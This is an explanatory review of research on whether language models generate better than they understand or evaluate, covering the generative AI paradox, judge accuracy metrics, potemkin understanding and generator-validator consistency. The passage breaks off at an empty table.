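# Language models that generate better than they understand or evaluate

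## What is being compared when generation is said to exceed understanding

Generative AI models produce text or images, and many can also answer questions about a text, mark an answer right or wrong, or pick the better of two drafts. People usually find judging easier than doing. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) give the examples that it is easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it, to check a solution than to find one, and to recognise Shakespeare's brilliance than to match it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical reason to expect the same of machines, since a system that reliably produces valid answers has in effect classified each candidate answer as valid or invalid. Several studies since 2023 have nonetheless reported a reversed gap, in which a model generates better than it understands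 or evaluates, though they do not all compare the same things.

In an early example from *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, for a two-paragraph story about three people building a house. GPT-4 wrote about an architect called Bob and his two friends, who spend years "saving money and sketching designs" before Bob draws a two-storey country house with a porch. When they asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 answered that the story mentions one sketch. West and colleagues count this as an error because Bob had sketched many designs over the years.

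That marking is debatable. In the story, all three friends spend years sketching, but the text describes only one drawing of the house they built, so "once" is a defensible reading. Another story in the same set is a clearer example. GPT-4 wrote about three scientists and their spaceship, then answered that they studied blueprints before deciding to build it, and also that they studied them because they were planning to build it. Those answers are hard to reconcile under any reading of the story. Neither example shows how often such errors happen, because West and colleagues wrote the questions by hand and looked for simple ones that GPT-4 got wrong.

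### How one model both writes and judges

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model receives "So long and thanks for" and returns a probability for each candidate: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program then samples, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds that token to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

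A language model answers questions by predicting text, just as it continues any other passage. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a likely continuation is "Charles", then "Darwin", because the model has learned from enormous amounts of text in which answers follow questions. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on instructions paired with good responses, then to give responses that people prefer, and finally on problems whose answers a program can check.

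Turning the same model into a judge takes only a different prompt. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) print one in full in *Do Before You Judge*. They instruct the model to act as an impartial judge, solve the problem itself step by step, compare its result with the answer under review, explain any difference, and finish with "Correct" or "Incorrect" in a fixed format. After these instructions they give the problem, in which Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and bakes 5 in a pie. The answer under review is 11, and the right one is 17. In this version, they also supply the model's own earlier solution for reference. The model continues the text token by token, as it does with any prompt, and the verdict is the last word or so.

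A model generates a written judgment the same way it generates any other text. It uses the same weights, the numbers set by training, and only the input text changes. A gap between writing and judging is therefore a gap between two tasks, and the wording of the judge's prompt can affect its size. Researchers can also read the model's probabilities directly instead of using its written verdict, but that is a separate measurement.

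"Generation" here means producing an answer, text or image in response to a task. "Evaluation" means judging whether an output is correct or good, or which of several is best. "Understanding" is harder to define, and the studies measure it by how well a model selects, explains, applies or answers questions about content, without making claims about inner experience. West and colleagues use selective tests, in which the model picks the right answer from given options, and interrogative tests, in which it answers questions about a model-generated text or image.

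*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) formally distinguishes three tasks. Let A be the set of all correct answers to a question Q. In generation, the model is given only Q and must produce a member of A. In a multiple-choice test, it is given Q, one member of A and several wrong answers, and must pick out the correct one. In verification, it is given Q and a response R, and must decide whether R belongs to A. Because the inputs differ, skill at one task does not guarantee skill at another.

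### Three claims under one description

The claim that models generate better than they understand can mean that a model scores higher at generating than at judging, here called the own-score claim. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested it by having a model write several answers to a question and scoring one picked at random, then prompting the same model to choose the best answer and scoring its choice. Both scores have the same range, so the difference between them is meaningful. On trivia questions, Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, scored 37.1% when the answer was picked at random and 20.2% when the model chose. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 53.2% with random picks and 56.4% with its own.

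The statement can also mean that a model judges worse than a person who generates equally well. West and colleagues propose this human-comparison claim under the name "generative AI paradox". Another reading, the weak-link claim, is that a model's abilities to generate and to judge are only weakly linked, so success at one is a poor guide to success at the other.

Some invented scores show how much these can differ. Suppose a model and a person each write answers to the same 100 questions, and separately judge someone else's answer to each one.

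| | Correct answers written | Correct rulings made |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 70 | 80 |
| Person | 70 | 95 |

The human-comparison claim is true here because the model and the person write equally well but the model judges 15 points worse. The own-score claim is false because the model judges 10 points better than it writes. If the judging scores were instead 65 for the model and 60 for the person, the model would judge worse than it writes but better than the person, so the own-score claim would be true and the human-comparison claim false. A study that tests only models therefore cannot establish the human-comparison claim, and showing that people judge better than a model does not establish the own-score claim.

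Some of West and colleagues' results resemble the table. The image generator Midjourney, with four attempts at each prompt, produced a matching picture for 63% of a set of difficult descriptions. A separate model, OpenCLIP, picked the better match from two pictures 85% of the time, which was above Midjourney's score but below the 100% that people achieved. West and colleagues reasonably assumed that ordinary people draw worse than Midjourney, but did not measure it. In text, when they gave GPT-4 exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with certain words in certain positions, it was often better at judging whether its sentence met them than at meeting them.

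The totals in the table can't settle the weak-link claim, because they don't show how often the model wrote a correct answer and made a correct ruling on the same question. The model wrote 70 correct answers and made 80 correct rulings, but it may have ruled correctly on all 70 of the questions it answered correctly, or on only 50 of them. With these same totals, the correlation between writing and judging across questions is about 0.76 if the overlap is 70, zero if it is 56, and about −0.33 if it is 50, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

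Researchers who measure the link between generating and evaluating get different results depending on what they correlate, but across models the link looks strong. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models as writers and again as judges, using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard for both. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 on one set of user instructions and 0.97 on a more technical set. These figures exclude just over half of the comparisons, those in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two texts swapped places. Without this filter, the correlation dropped considerably. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 for mathematics, general knowledge and code.

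Within a single model, the link between answering and judging is much weaker. Lin and colleagues tested, question by question, whether 11 models that could answer a question also correctly judged a different model's answer to it. They controlled for whether that answer was right, because models judge right answers far more accurately than wrong ones. The remaining correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases (11 models on three datasets) and never exceeded 0.5. Across the same 11 models, however, those that answered better also tended to judge better. West and colleagues instead compared performance across tasks, and found that judging improved more steeply with generating for humans than for GPT-4.

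These findings are compatible. Stronger models are better at both writing and judging, which is enough to produce a high correlation across models, even if success at one task on a particular question may predict little about success at the other. A high correlation also doesn't count against the own-score claim. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower at judging than at writing, the correlation would be perfect and every model would have a reversed gap. Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that their measure requires only that better writers be better judges and that any model's judgments may still conflict with its own output.

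### Chance level and balanced accuracy

The own-score claim needs two scores that mean the same thing, and raw percentages often do not, partly because tests differ in chance level, the score that guessing would get. Chance level is 25% on a test with four options, 10% on a test with ten, and close to zero on open questions. Suppose a model writes the right answer to 60 questions out of 100 and picks the right option on 70 when it sees four. It looks better at recognising than at producing, but a model that knew 60 answers and guessed blindly at the other 40 would get 10 of those right on average, and would also score 70. In the two-picture test above, guessing gives 50%. If OpenCLIP either recognised the match or guessed at random, its 85% corresponds to recognising about 69%, and its lead over Midjourney's 63% shrinks from 22 points to 6.

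The true floor on a multiple-choice test can be higher than chance, because the options themselves can contain clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used four-option exam, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option successor for which another model had written many of the wrong answers. A model that sees the question may not rely on these clues, but its score alone cannot show whether it does.

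Tests in which a judge accepts or rejects single answers have a further trouble, which is the mix of right and wrong. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and then marks its own work by accepting everything. Its rulings are 90% accurate, exactly its generating score, though it has detected nothing. Balanced accuracy exposes this by averaging two shares:

Balanced accuracy = (share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected) / 2

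The judge that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%, the same as coin-tossing, whatever the mix of correct and wrong answers. A judge that accepts 80 of the 90 correct answers and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of about 84%. Its plain accuracy is 88%, two points below both the judge that accepts everything and the model's generating score. On plain accuracy, this useful judge would be recorded as showing a reversed gap.

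*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real choice of this sort at Meta, between two AI judges that flag responses breaking safety rules. Only 8.3% of the test responses broke the rules. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other responses, while the second caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge scored higher on plain accuracy, by 90% to 85%, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%.

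Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, which may not suit every purpose. Davidson and colleagues also define a measure that subtracts the score a judge could get by always giving the more common verdict. If one candidate answer in ten is wrong, a judge must then beat 90% to count as useful, and the careful judge with 88% would fail. That is the right result for someone who only wants as few wrong verdicts as possible, but not for someone who wants to find the errors, which is usually the purpose of having a judge. Real models lean towards accepting answers. All 11 that Lin and colleagues tested called more answers correct than were correct, by between 11 and 22 percentage points on average.

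## The generative AI paradox and its experiments on text

*The Generative AI Paradox* appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024. Its hypothesis is a conditional statement about one task at a time:

If g(human, t) = g(generator, t), then u(human, t) − u(judge, t) > ε

Here t is the task, such as summarising a news article. The function g gives a score for generating on that task, and u gives a score on a test of understanding. The generator is the model that writes the answer and the judge is the model that takes the test, though in the text experiments one model did both. Under the formula, a person who generates as well as the model should beat it at understanding by more than ε, a margin that excludes trivial differences. The preprint had a single term for the model. The final version separates generator and judge, which lets the formula cover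 image tests, in which one system draws and another answers.

This is the human-comparison claim. The formula doesn't compare g with u, and in the invented table above it holds for any ε below 15. West and colleagues also use wording that fits the other two claims. They write that models "acquire generation abilities more effectively than understanding", which sounds like the own-score claim, and that generative ability is "not contingent upon" understanding, which is closer to the weak-link claim. Evidence for the formula doesn't automatically support either of these. They never give ε a value, so the formula also doesn't specify how large a difference must be to count.

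Because people who write exactly as well as GPT-4 on a given task would be hard to recruit, West and colleagues tested a looser prediction, that models match or beat people at generating but do worse than people at picking out the right answer. They also predicted that models would struggle with simple questions about text they had just written, even though people could answer such questions about their own writing.

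### Choosing the right answer

To test the first prediction, West and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in two forms, as open questions and as multiple choice. In one example, Austin has a rough day at work, goes to a bar and has a drink, and the question is why. GPT-4 wrote that he probably wanted to relax, unwind or escape the stress of the day. Given the options "Settle down", "Go to the bar" and "Order a drink", it chose "Go to the bar", although "Settle down" was closest to its written answer.

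The tasks came from 13 existing datasets. Five test common sense, three test dialogue, two test reading comprehension, two test whether one statement supports another, and one, XSUM, consists of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Eleven of the 13 already had answer options. Each model answered 500 items per task between July and September 2023, with no worked examples in the prompt.

The human scores came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where 130 workers had passed a paid qualification round. Three workers judged whether each model-written answer was acceptable, and the majority decided. Workers also took the multiple-choice tests, again with three people per item and a majority vote. For the human generation score, workers rated the existing human-written reference answers that came with the datasets.

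On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models scored above humans at generating and below them at choosing. Both models did so on 7 of those datasets, so the pattern appeared in 17 of the 26 pairings of a model with a dataset. If models and people were equally good at both tasks and luck alone decided who scored higher, the pattern would appear in about a quarter of the pairings, or six or seven. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the overall result, even though the pairings are not independent.

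The count is less informative about any single dataset because it records which side scored higher but not by how much. Two scores near 90%, each based on 500 answers, can differ by almost four points through sampling error alone. On three datasets, neither model's results matched the prediction.

Workers also compared GPT-4's answers directly with the human reference answers and ticked reasons for their choice. They often preferred GPT-4's answers, and often GPT-3.5's too, for being longer, more elegant and more informative. Those who preferred the human answer usually liked its brevity. Both kinds of answer had scored high on correctness, so the preference is mostly about style and detail.

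### A score below chance

The most striking number in the text experiments comes from changing the wrong answer options. Only two of the datasets, XSUM and the dialogue dataset FaithDial, had no options of their own, so West and colleagues supplied three wrong ones for each item. With four options, chance is 25%.

In the easy version, the wrong options are right answers to other items. In one FaithDial conversation about surfing, a speaker who is afraid of sharks wants to know whether there are waves outside the ocean. The right option mentions lakes and rivers. Among the wrong options, one is about courtship, another offers sympathy for something terrible, and a third is about the first person to climb something. Anyone who had followed the conversation could rule these out.

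The hard negatives are much closer to the right answer. To make one, West and colleagues took the source text and replaced up to two names or other entities with others of the same type from the same document. For instance, if an article about a fire in Belfast also mentions Dublin, the altered version might place the fire in Dublin. They then had GPT-4 write a response to the altered text. This response reads well and stays on topic, but it should be wrong about the original.

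GPT-4 picked the right XSUM summary 100% of the time when the wrong options were easy to rule out, and 19% of the time when they were hard to rule out. Its accuracy fell less on FaithDial. People's accuracy stayed high in both versions. West and colleagues found that models made the most mistakes on long and difficult material, such as summaries of long documents. They take the result as a sign that GPT-4's ability to recognise a right answer is fragile.

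Difficulty could lower GPT-4's score to the 25% expected from guessing, but it doesn't explain a score of 19%. Assuming this test used 500 items, as the others did, guessing would score that low only about once in a thousand attempts. So GPT-4 was probably not guessing, and something in the options was drawing it away from the reference summary. Guessing among the three options GPT-4 rejected on each question would have scored 27%.

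One possible explanation for the 19% is that GPT-4 had written all three wrong options, while a journalist had written the right one. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed GPT-4 pairs of summaries of the same XSUM article, one its own and the other by a person or another model, and asked which it preferred. On average it gave its own summary a probability of 0.71, where 0.5 would mean no preference, and its bias was strongest against human summaries. When they labelled each summary with its source, the probability was 0.73 with true labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped, so GPT-4 was responding to the supposed author as well as to the text. These summaries contained no planted errors, however, so the same bias could explain the 19% only if it were strong enough to outweigh a wrong name or place.

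Each reference summary in XSUM is the sentence that introduces the article on the BBC's website, and journalists often put facts there that the article doesn't repeat. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three trained annotators check 500 of these sentences against their articles. In 76.9% of them, all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. One reference dates a London mayoral election to 2016, which is correct but isn't in the article. A judge that checks each option strictly against the article would reject that sentence and then have to choose among the three others.

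Some of the options counted as wrong may have been correct. A one-sentence summary mentions only a few of the names in an article, so GPT-4's summary of an altered article could leave out both altered names and so also be true of the original. West and colleagues had workers verify the wrong options in their image tests, but they describe no such check for text.

GPT-4 wrote the hard negatives for both FaithDial and XSUM, so a preference for its own writing doesn't by itself explain why the XSUM result was so much worse. The difference could arise because FaithDial's reference answers, unlike XSUM's, are meant to contain only what the supplied source supports. It could also come from the greater length of news articles, as West and colleagues suggest.

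People's high scores weaken all of these objections somewhat, because people should also have struggled if the reference were unsupported or another option were equally good. But they may have spotted the reference by its style, since the other three options came from the same writer. Chandak and colleagues describe how test-takers can score well on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by picking the odd one out without reading the question. Nobody has checked whether Mechanical Turk workers did this on XSUM. A cleaner test would have GPT-4 rewrite the reference summary too, so that all four options shared a style.

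The 19% score also affects West and colleagues' comparison across tasks. They found that judging scores rise more steeply with generating scores for people than for GPT-4, and they used the hard-negative scores for XSUM and FaithDial in that comparison. With only 13 tasks, one score as low as 19% can considerably change the slope of GPT-4's line, so part of the difference may come from this single test.

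### Questions about the model's own text

In the interrogative tests, West and colleagues reversed the usual tasks. The model received an XSUM reference summary and wrote an article to go with it. It was then given its article again and had to pick the best summary from the same options as before. For Mutual+, a dialogue dataset, the model wrote the conversation leading up to a given line and then chose the line that best continued it. For HellaSwag, a commonsense dataset, it wrote the passage before a given sentence and then chose the best continuation. West and colleagues kept only texts that workers had accepted as correct, and workers answered the same questions about them.

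GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated well but made frequent errors on these questions, and people consistently did better. Memory doesn't explain the errors, since the text was in the prompt each time. The XSUM version also avoids the problem of unsupported references, because the model wrote the article from the reference summary, so the summary's facts should be in the article. Contamination is an unlikely explanation too, because the model had just written the article and, unlike a public dataset, it can't have been in the training data.

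The wrong endings in HellaSwag are wrong for the original passage, but more than one of them might fit a newly written passage. People faced the same ambiguity but still scored higher. On the three datasets that appear in both kinds of test, GPT-4's interrogative and selective scores seemed to rise and fall together, although West and colleagues say this needs further study.

When writing had to meet exact constraints, however, GPT-4 was often better at judging text than at generating it. West and colleagues gave it 13 kinds of writing task, with 50 examples of each. An easy task was to write a sentence containing three given words, and a harder one was to write a paragraph of exactly four sentences, each with 10 to 15 words. West and colleagues suggest that precise constraints are easy to check and leave a model little freedom. If they are right, the opposite pattern, which they found elsewhere,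 applies to tasks with many acceptable answers.

### Who the humans were

Some of this evidence doesn't depend on assumptions about writing. On most of the datasets, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 chose the right answer less often than Mechanical Turk workers did, and both models answered questions about their own text less accurately than the workers. But the hypothesis also requires that people and the model generate equally well, because a model that is worse than people at both tasks is just a weaker model, not a paradox.

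The human generation score is a poor guide here because the people who wrote the reference answers in the text experiments did not take the multiple-choice tests. Some of the references were also not serious attempts at the task. "Settle down" works well enough as a multiple-choice option, but few people would stop there if asked to explain why Austin went to the bar. GPT-4's answer gave several plausible reasons in a full sentence.

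There is direct evidence that the references in news datasets understate how well people can summarize. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), researchers asked freelance writers to summarize articles as if for a newsletter. Raters scored these summaries much higher than the original references in XSUM and in CNN/DailyMail, another news dataset. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports that, in the same research, summaries by language models averaged 4.5 out of 5 and the original references averaged 3.6. A model can therefore outscore the XSUM references without outscoring a person who is trying to write a good summary.

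If the human writing score is too low, correcting it may erase GPT-4's lead on some datasets, which would then no longer fit the prediction. The formula could still hold, because it is about a person who writes exactly as well as the model, and nobody would have tested such a person.

In the reverse case, where people write worse than the model, West and colleagues assume that anyone who improved enough to match it would judge even better than the workers did. This is plausible, and they cite research on human expertise in which basic understanding comes before expert performance, but their own data can't confirm it. They found a link between human writing and human judging across tasks, meaning that people judged well on the tasks where the human answers were good, which doesn't show that better writers are better judges.

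In the interrogative tests, West and colleagues assumed that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly, and chose not to collect such writing because doing so would be complex. They reason that the workers already answered questions about the models' text better than the models did, and should do better still on text they wrote themselves. They add that the workers were not experts and might find it hard to write as well as the model, and they expect the model to fall even further behind human experts.

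That argument covers only understanding. It is unknown whether the workers could have written equally good articles and dialogues. West and colleagues assume that people couldn't produce such text "at the same speed or scale", but the formula accounts for speed and scale only if g measures them. The workers rated only whether a text was acceptable, so a person who slowly wrote one good article would match the model on that article.

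The multiple-choice comparison also gave people a small advantage. Each human answer was a vote among three workers, while each model answer was a single sample. Pairs of workers agreed 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset. If their mistakes were independent and each item had two possible verdicts, each worker would have been right about 95% to 98% of the time, and a vote of three would have added between one and five points. That is too little to explain the collapse on XSUM, but it is enough to change whether people or models score higher on a dataset where their scores are close.

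Sampling may also have lowered the models' scores. West and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so the program drew each token according to the model's unaltered probabilities. A model that gave the right option a probability of 80% on every question would score 80% this way, but 100% if the program always took the most likely option. The size of any effect depends on how often GPT-4 gave substantial probability to more than one option, which the researchers didn't measure.

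The effect of the workers' preference for longer answers is harder to assess. The counts of 10 and 7 datasets are based on separate judgments of whether an answer was acceptable, so the preference did not affect them directly. But workers who like full, well-written answers may also accept them more readily, and an answer that gives three possible reasons is more likely to include a good one. Either would raise the models' generation scores relative to short references. West and colleagues treat the preference as further evidence that models excel at generating, and don't discuss whether it could have biased the judgments.

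They do respond to the concern that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had seen the public datasets in training. They argue that this should help generating and choosing about equally. It might help choosing more, since a memorised dataset includes the exact wording of the right option. In that case the models' true deficit in choosing would be larger than the reported one, so the objection doesn't weaken their conclusion. Clues in the answer options would also hide part of the deficit if GPT-4 used them, because they would raise its score at choosing. In Chandak and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained only on HellaSwag's answer options picked the right ending 87% of the time without seeing the passage.

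### Evidence from later models

These results are for the summer 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. West and colleagues expected the paradox to be more pronounced in smaller or weaker models, because it was often stronger in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-4. By the same reasoning, it should shrink as models improve. No one appears to have rerun their text experiments, with a human baseline, on models from 2025 or 2026 and published the results, so we don't know whether the paradox has shrunk.

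*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) is the closest thing to a rerun of the interrogative test, and it uses models from 2024. Five models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, explained 20 concepts in each of 14 subjects. Each model then wrote multiple-choice questions from its own explanations, reworded each question three times, and answered them all without seeing the explanations. The models scored lower on these questions than on MMLU-Pro, the ten-option exam whose subjects supplied the concepts. The gap was largest in subjects such as biology and psychology, where their MMLU-Pro scores were high.

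A low score in this test has several possible causes. The model wrote both the questions and the answer key, so if the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro list faulty explanations and badly built questions as possible causes, along with weak reasoning. The questions also differ from those in MMLU-Pro, which makes the fall in scores hard to interpret. The models were fairly consistent, with averages from 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a scale where 1 means choosing the same option for every wording of a question. No people took the test, so it can't show whether a person who explained the concepts equally well would have done better.

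Results from 2025 go against the claim that models score higher when generating answers than when choosing between them. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on MMLU-Pro and hard competition mathematics, with and without answer options. Models of every size did much better with options. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, answered only about 60% of the questions correctly without them, while models a quarter of that size seemed close to mastering the multiple-choice versions. Options make a task easier for people too, and this study also has no human scores, so it doesn't test West and colleagues' hypothesis, which compares models with people.

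## Defining a concept, using it, and agreeing with one's own output

People who can explain a rule can usually follow it, but language models sometimes explain a rule well and then break it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It answered correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and the second and fourth ended in "frost" and "lost". GPT-4o filled the blank with "soft", which is closer in sound to "frost" and "lost" than to "out". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

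GPT-4o failed in two ways here. It misapplied a rule that it had stated correctly, and it contradicted itself by choosing a word to complete a rhyme and then answering that the word doesn't rhyme. Researchers need a correct answer to compare against when they test for misapplied rules, but they can detect a contradiction from just two outputs of the same model. Testing for contradictions takes less work, but it doesn't show whether either output is correct.

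### Stating a rule and misapplying it

Mancoridis and colleagues start from how exams work for people. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but teachers trust it because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

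In their notation, X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each text in X as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set S of texts for which this is true:

If f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Any person who gets the whole keystone right has understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets the keystone right but its interpretation still differs from f*. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly made empty land look settled. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, a high score on a human exam may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person, which would undermine many benchmarks.

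Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones in their experiment, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, each defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them. The models then had to use the same concepts in three kinds of task.

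In the classification task, a model labeled each example as a true instance of the concept or not. For literary techniques and game theory, half of the examples were true instances. For psychological biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias.

In the generation task, the model had to write an instance of the concept that met extra constraints. A literary example might have to be about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". A game-theory example might need a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the editing task, the model had to change a text so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one, for example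 by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on these tasks, counting only the concepts that the model had defined correctly. For classification, where guessing would get half the answers right, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it:

Potemkin rate for classification = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 1 on that task therefore means the model did no better than guessing. Across the seven models, the rate was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. Without the doubling, this means the models got about 28% of classifications wrong, compared with 40% of the answers on each of the other tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generation, with 23% wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%.

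These figures don't establish the own-score claim, that models write better than they judge. Before the correction for guessing, the models made fewer errors when classifying than when generating, and only the correction reverses the order. The averages also combine opposite results from different subjects. In game theory, the average model's error rate was 21% when classifying and 71% when generating examples. For psychological biases, the rates were 35% and 16%. The extra constraints probably explain part of the game-theory result, because a model can know what a zero-sum game is and still fail to build one around several prescribed payoffs.

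The potemkin rate also can't show how well a correct definition predicts correct use of the concept. That would require comparing it with the error rate on concepts that the models defined wrongly, and only 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of decisions by AI agents, allows this kind of comparison. It records whether a model answers factual questions about a situation correctly and whether it then makes the right decision, and reports how often each of the four combinations occurs.

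### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues describe GPT-4o's answers about the poem as "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", but they collected no human scores on their tasks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to apply what they learned. It also argues that there is no proof that any particular keystone is sufficient evidence of understanding, and that the doubling inflates the rates.

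Doubling has a legitimate purpose, although it does make the classification rate easy to misread. The post's table wrongly halves the generation and editing rates as well, which makes the models look better than they were. Its author still regards the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would make fewer errors than the 20% to 30% in the recalculated table.

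Mancoridis and colleagues do not appear to have replied, but they anticipated two objections of this kind in their paper. One is that a definition alone may be too weak a keystone. They therefore looked at concepts that a model had defined correctly and for which it had also classified up to four examples correctly, and found only a modest improvement on ten further examples.

The other objection is that people might fail these tasks too. The paper responds with a selection of mistakes that it says nobody who understood the concept would make. Some do fit that description. GPT-4o correctly stated that two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then proposed a length of 4 for a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2. But selected mistakes can't show how often people would go wrong on the full set of tasks. Someone who knows what a Shakespearean sonnet is may still write a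 line that doesn't scan, and many people would need several attempts at the payoff tables.

The formal definition treats each model as having one fixed interpretation of a concept, so even a slip like these, a single wrong label, counts as a misunderstanding. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) drops that assumption. On this view, abilities that go together in a person who understands something, such as explaining a rhyme scheme and writing in it, may be only loosely connected in a model. The rhyme example alone can't show whether GPT-4o lacked the relevant mechanism, had it but didn't use it, misapplied it, or applied it correctly and then overrode the result.

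The experiment therefore shows only that these seven models could define a concept correctly and still misuse it, and that they did so too often for the errors to be rare lapses. People who define the same concepts equally well would plausibly make fewer errors, but this is untested, so the comparison with humans remains open here as well.

### Measuring whether a model agrees with itself

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked "what is 7+8?", but answered "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* to introduce generator–validator consistency, which is how often a model's later judgment of its own output agrees with what the model was doing when it generated that output. They compared written responses, but researchers can also measure consistency using the probabilities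 a model assigns.

The obvious test is to have a model answer a question and then ask it whether the answer is right. But a model that approved everything would then score 100%. To prevent this, Li and colleagues asked for a correct answer half of the time and a deliberately wrong one the other half, at random. Let r be 1 if the prompt asked for a correct answer and −1 if it asked for a wrong one. Let v be 1 if the model later judges the answer correct and −1 if it judges it wrong. The model is consistent when

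v = r

A model that approves everything now scores about 50%. On other tasks, the model had to choose between its own output and an alternative, shown in random order. For instance, after rewriting a sentence to be funnier, it had to pick the funnier of the original and the rewrite.

In June 2023, GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time and GPT-4 75.8%, averaged over five tasks. GPT-4's consistency ranged from 95.3% on trivia questions to 52.0%, close to chance, on a task that required writing in line with a persona's beliefs even when the assignment conflicted with them. Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model, averaged 59.9% over six tasks.

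Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca to be more consistent. They collected its answers and judgments, discarded every pair that disagreed, and trained the original model on the rest. They repeated the process twice, each time collecting new pairs from the latest version. The method requires no answer key. Consistency rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round and 94.1% after three, whereas training on all the pairs resulted in 63.4%. The starting figure is above 59.9% because the model now wrote out its reasoning on two arithmetic tasks.

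Mancoridis and colleagues included a similar measure in their potemkin study and called it incoherence. Nine models each wrote five true and five false examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, each model then judged whether its own examples were instances of the concept. Incoherence is twice the share of judgments that contradict the original instruction, so 0 means full agreement and 1 means chance-level agreement.

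The average score was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so each contradicted itself on almost a third of its own examples. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length before answering, scored only 0.03 and 0.04. Mancoridis and colleagues take the contradictions as a sign that models hold conflicting versions of a concept, since a model with one stable but mistaken version would make the same mistake both times.

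### Twelve tests on newer models

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (ICML 2026), Mancoridis and Hitzig extended this approach to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took questions from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work, and had each model name the concept behind each question, which gave 491 concepts and 3,951 test instances. In each instance, a model produced something to a specification and then judged or solved what it had produced.

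Because the tests differ in chance level, they corrected each agreement rate p for the rate p₀ that guessing would give:

Corrected agreement = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for anything worse than chance. Ten of the twelve tests end in a yes-or-no question, so for them p₀ is 50%. These are the averages across the ten models:

| What the model had to write | Cases where it later agreed | Corrected agreement |
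|---|---|---|
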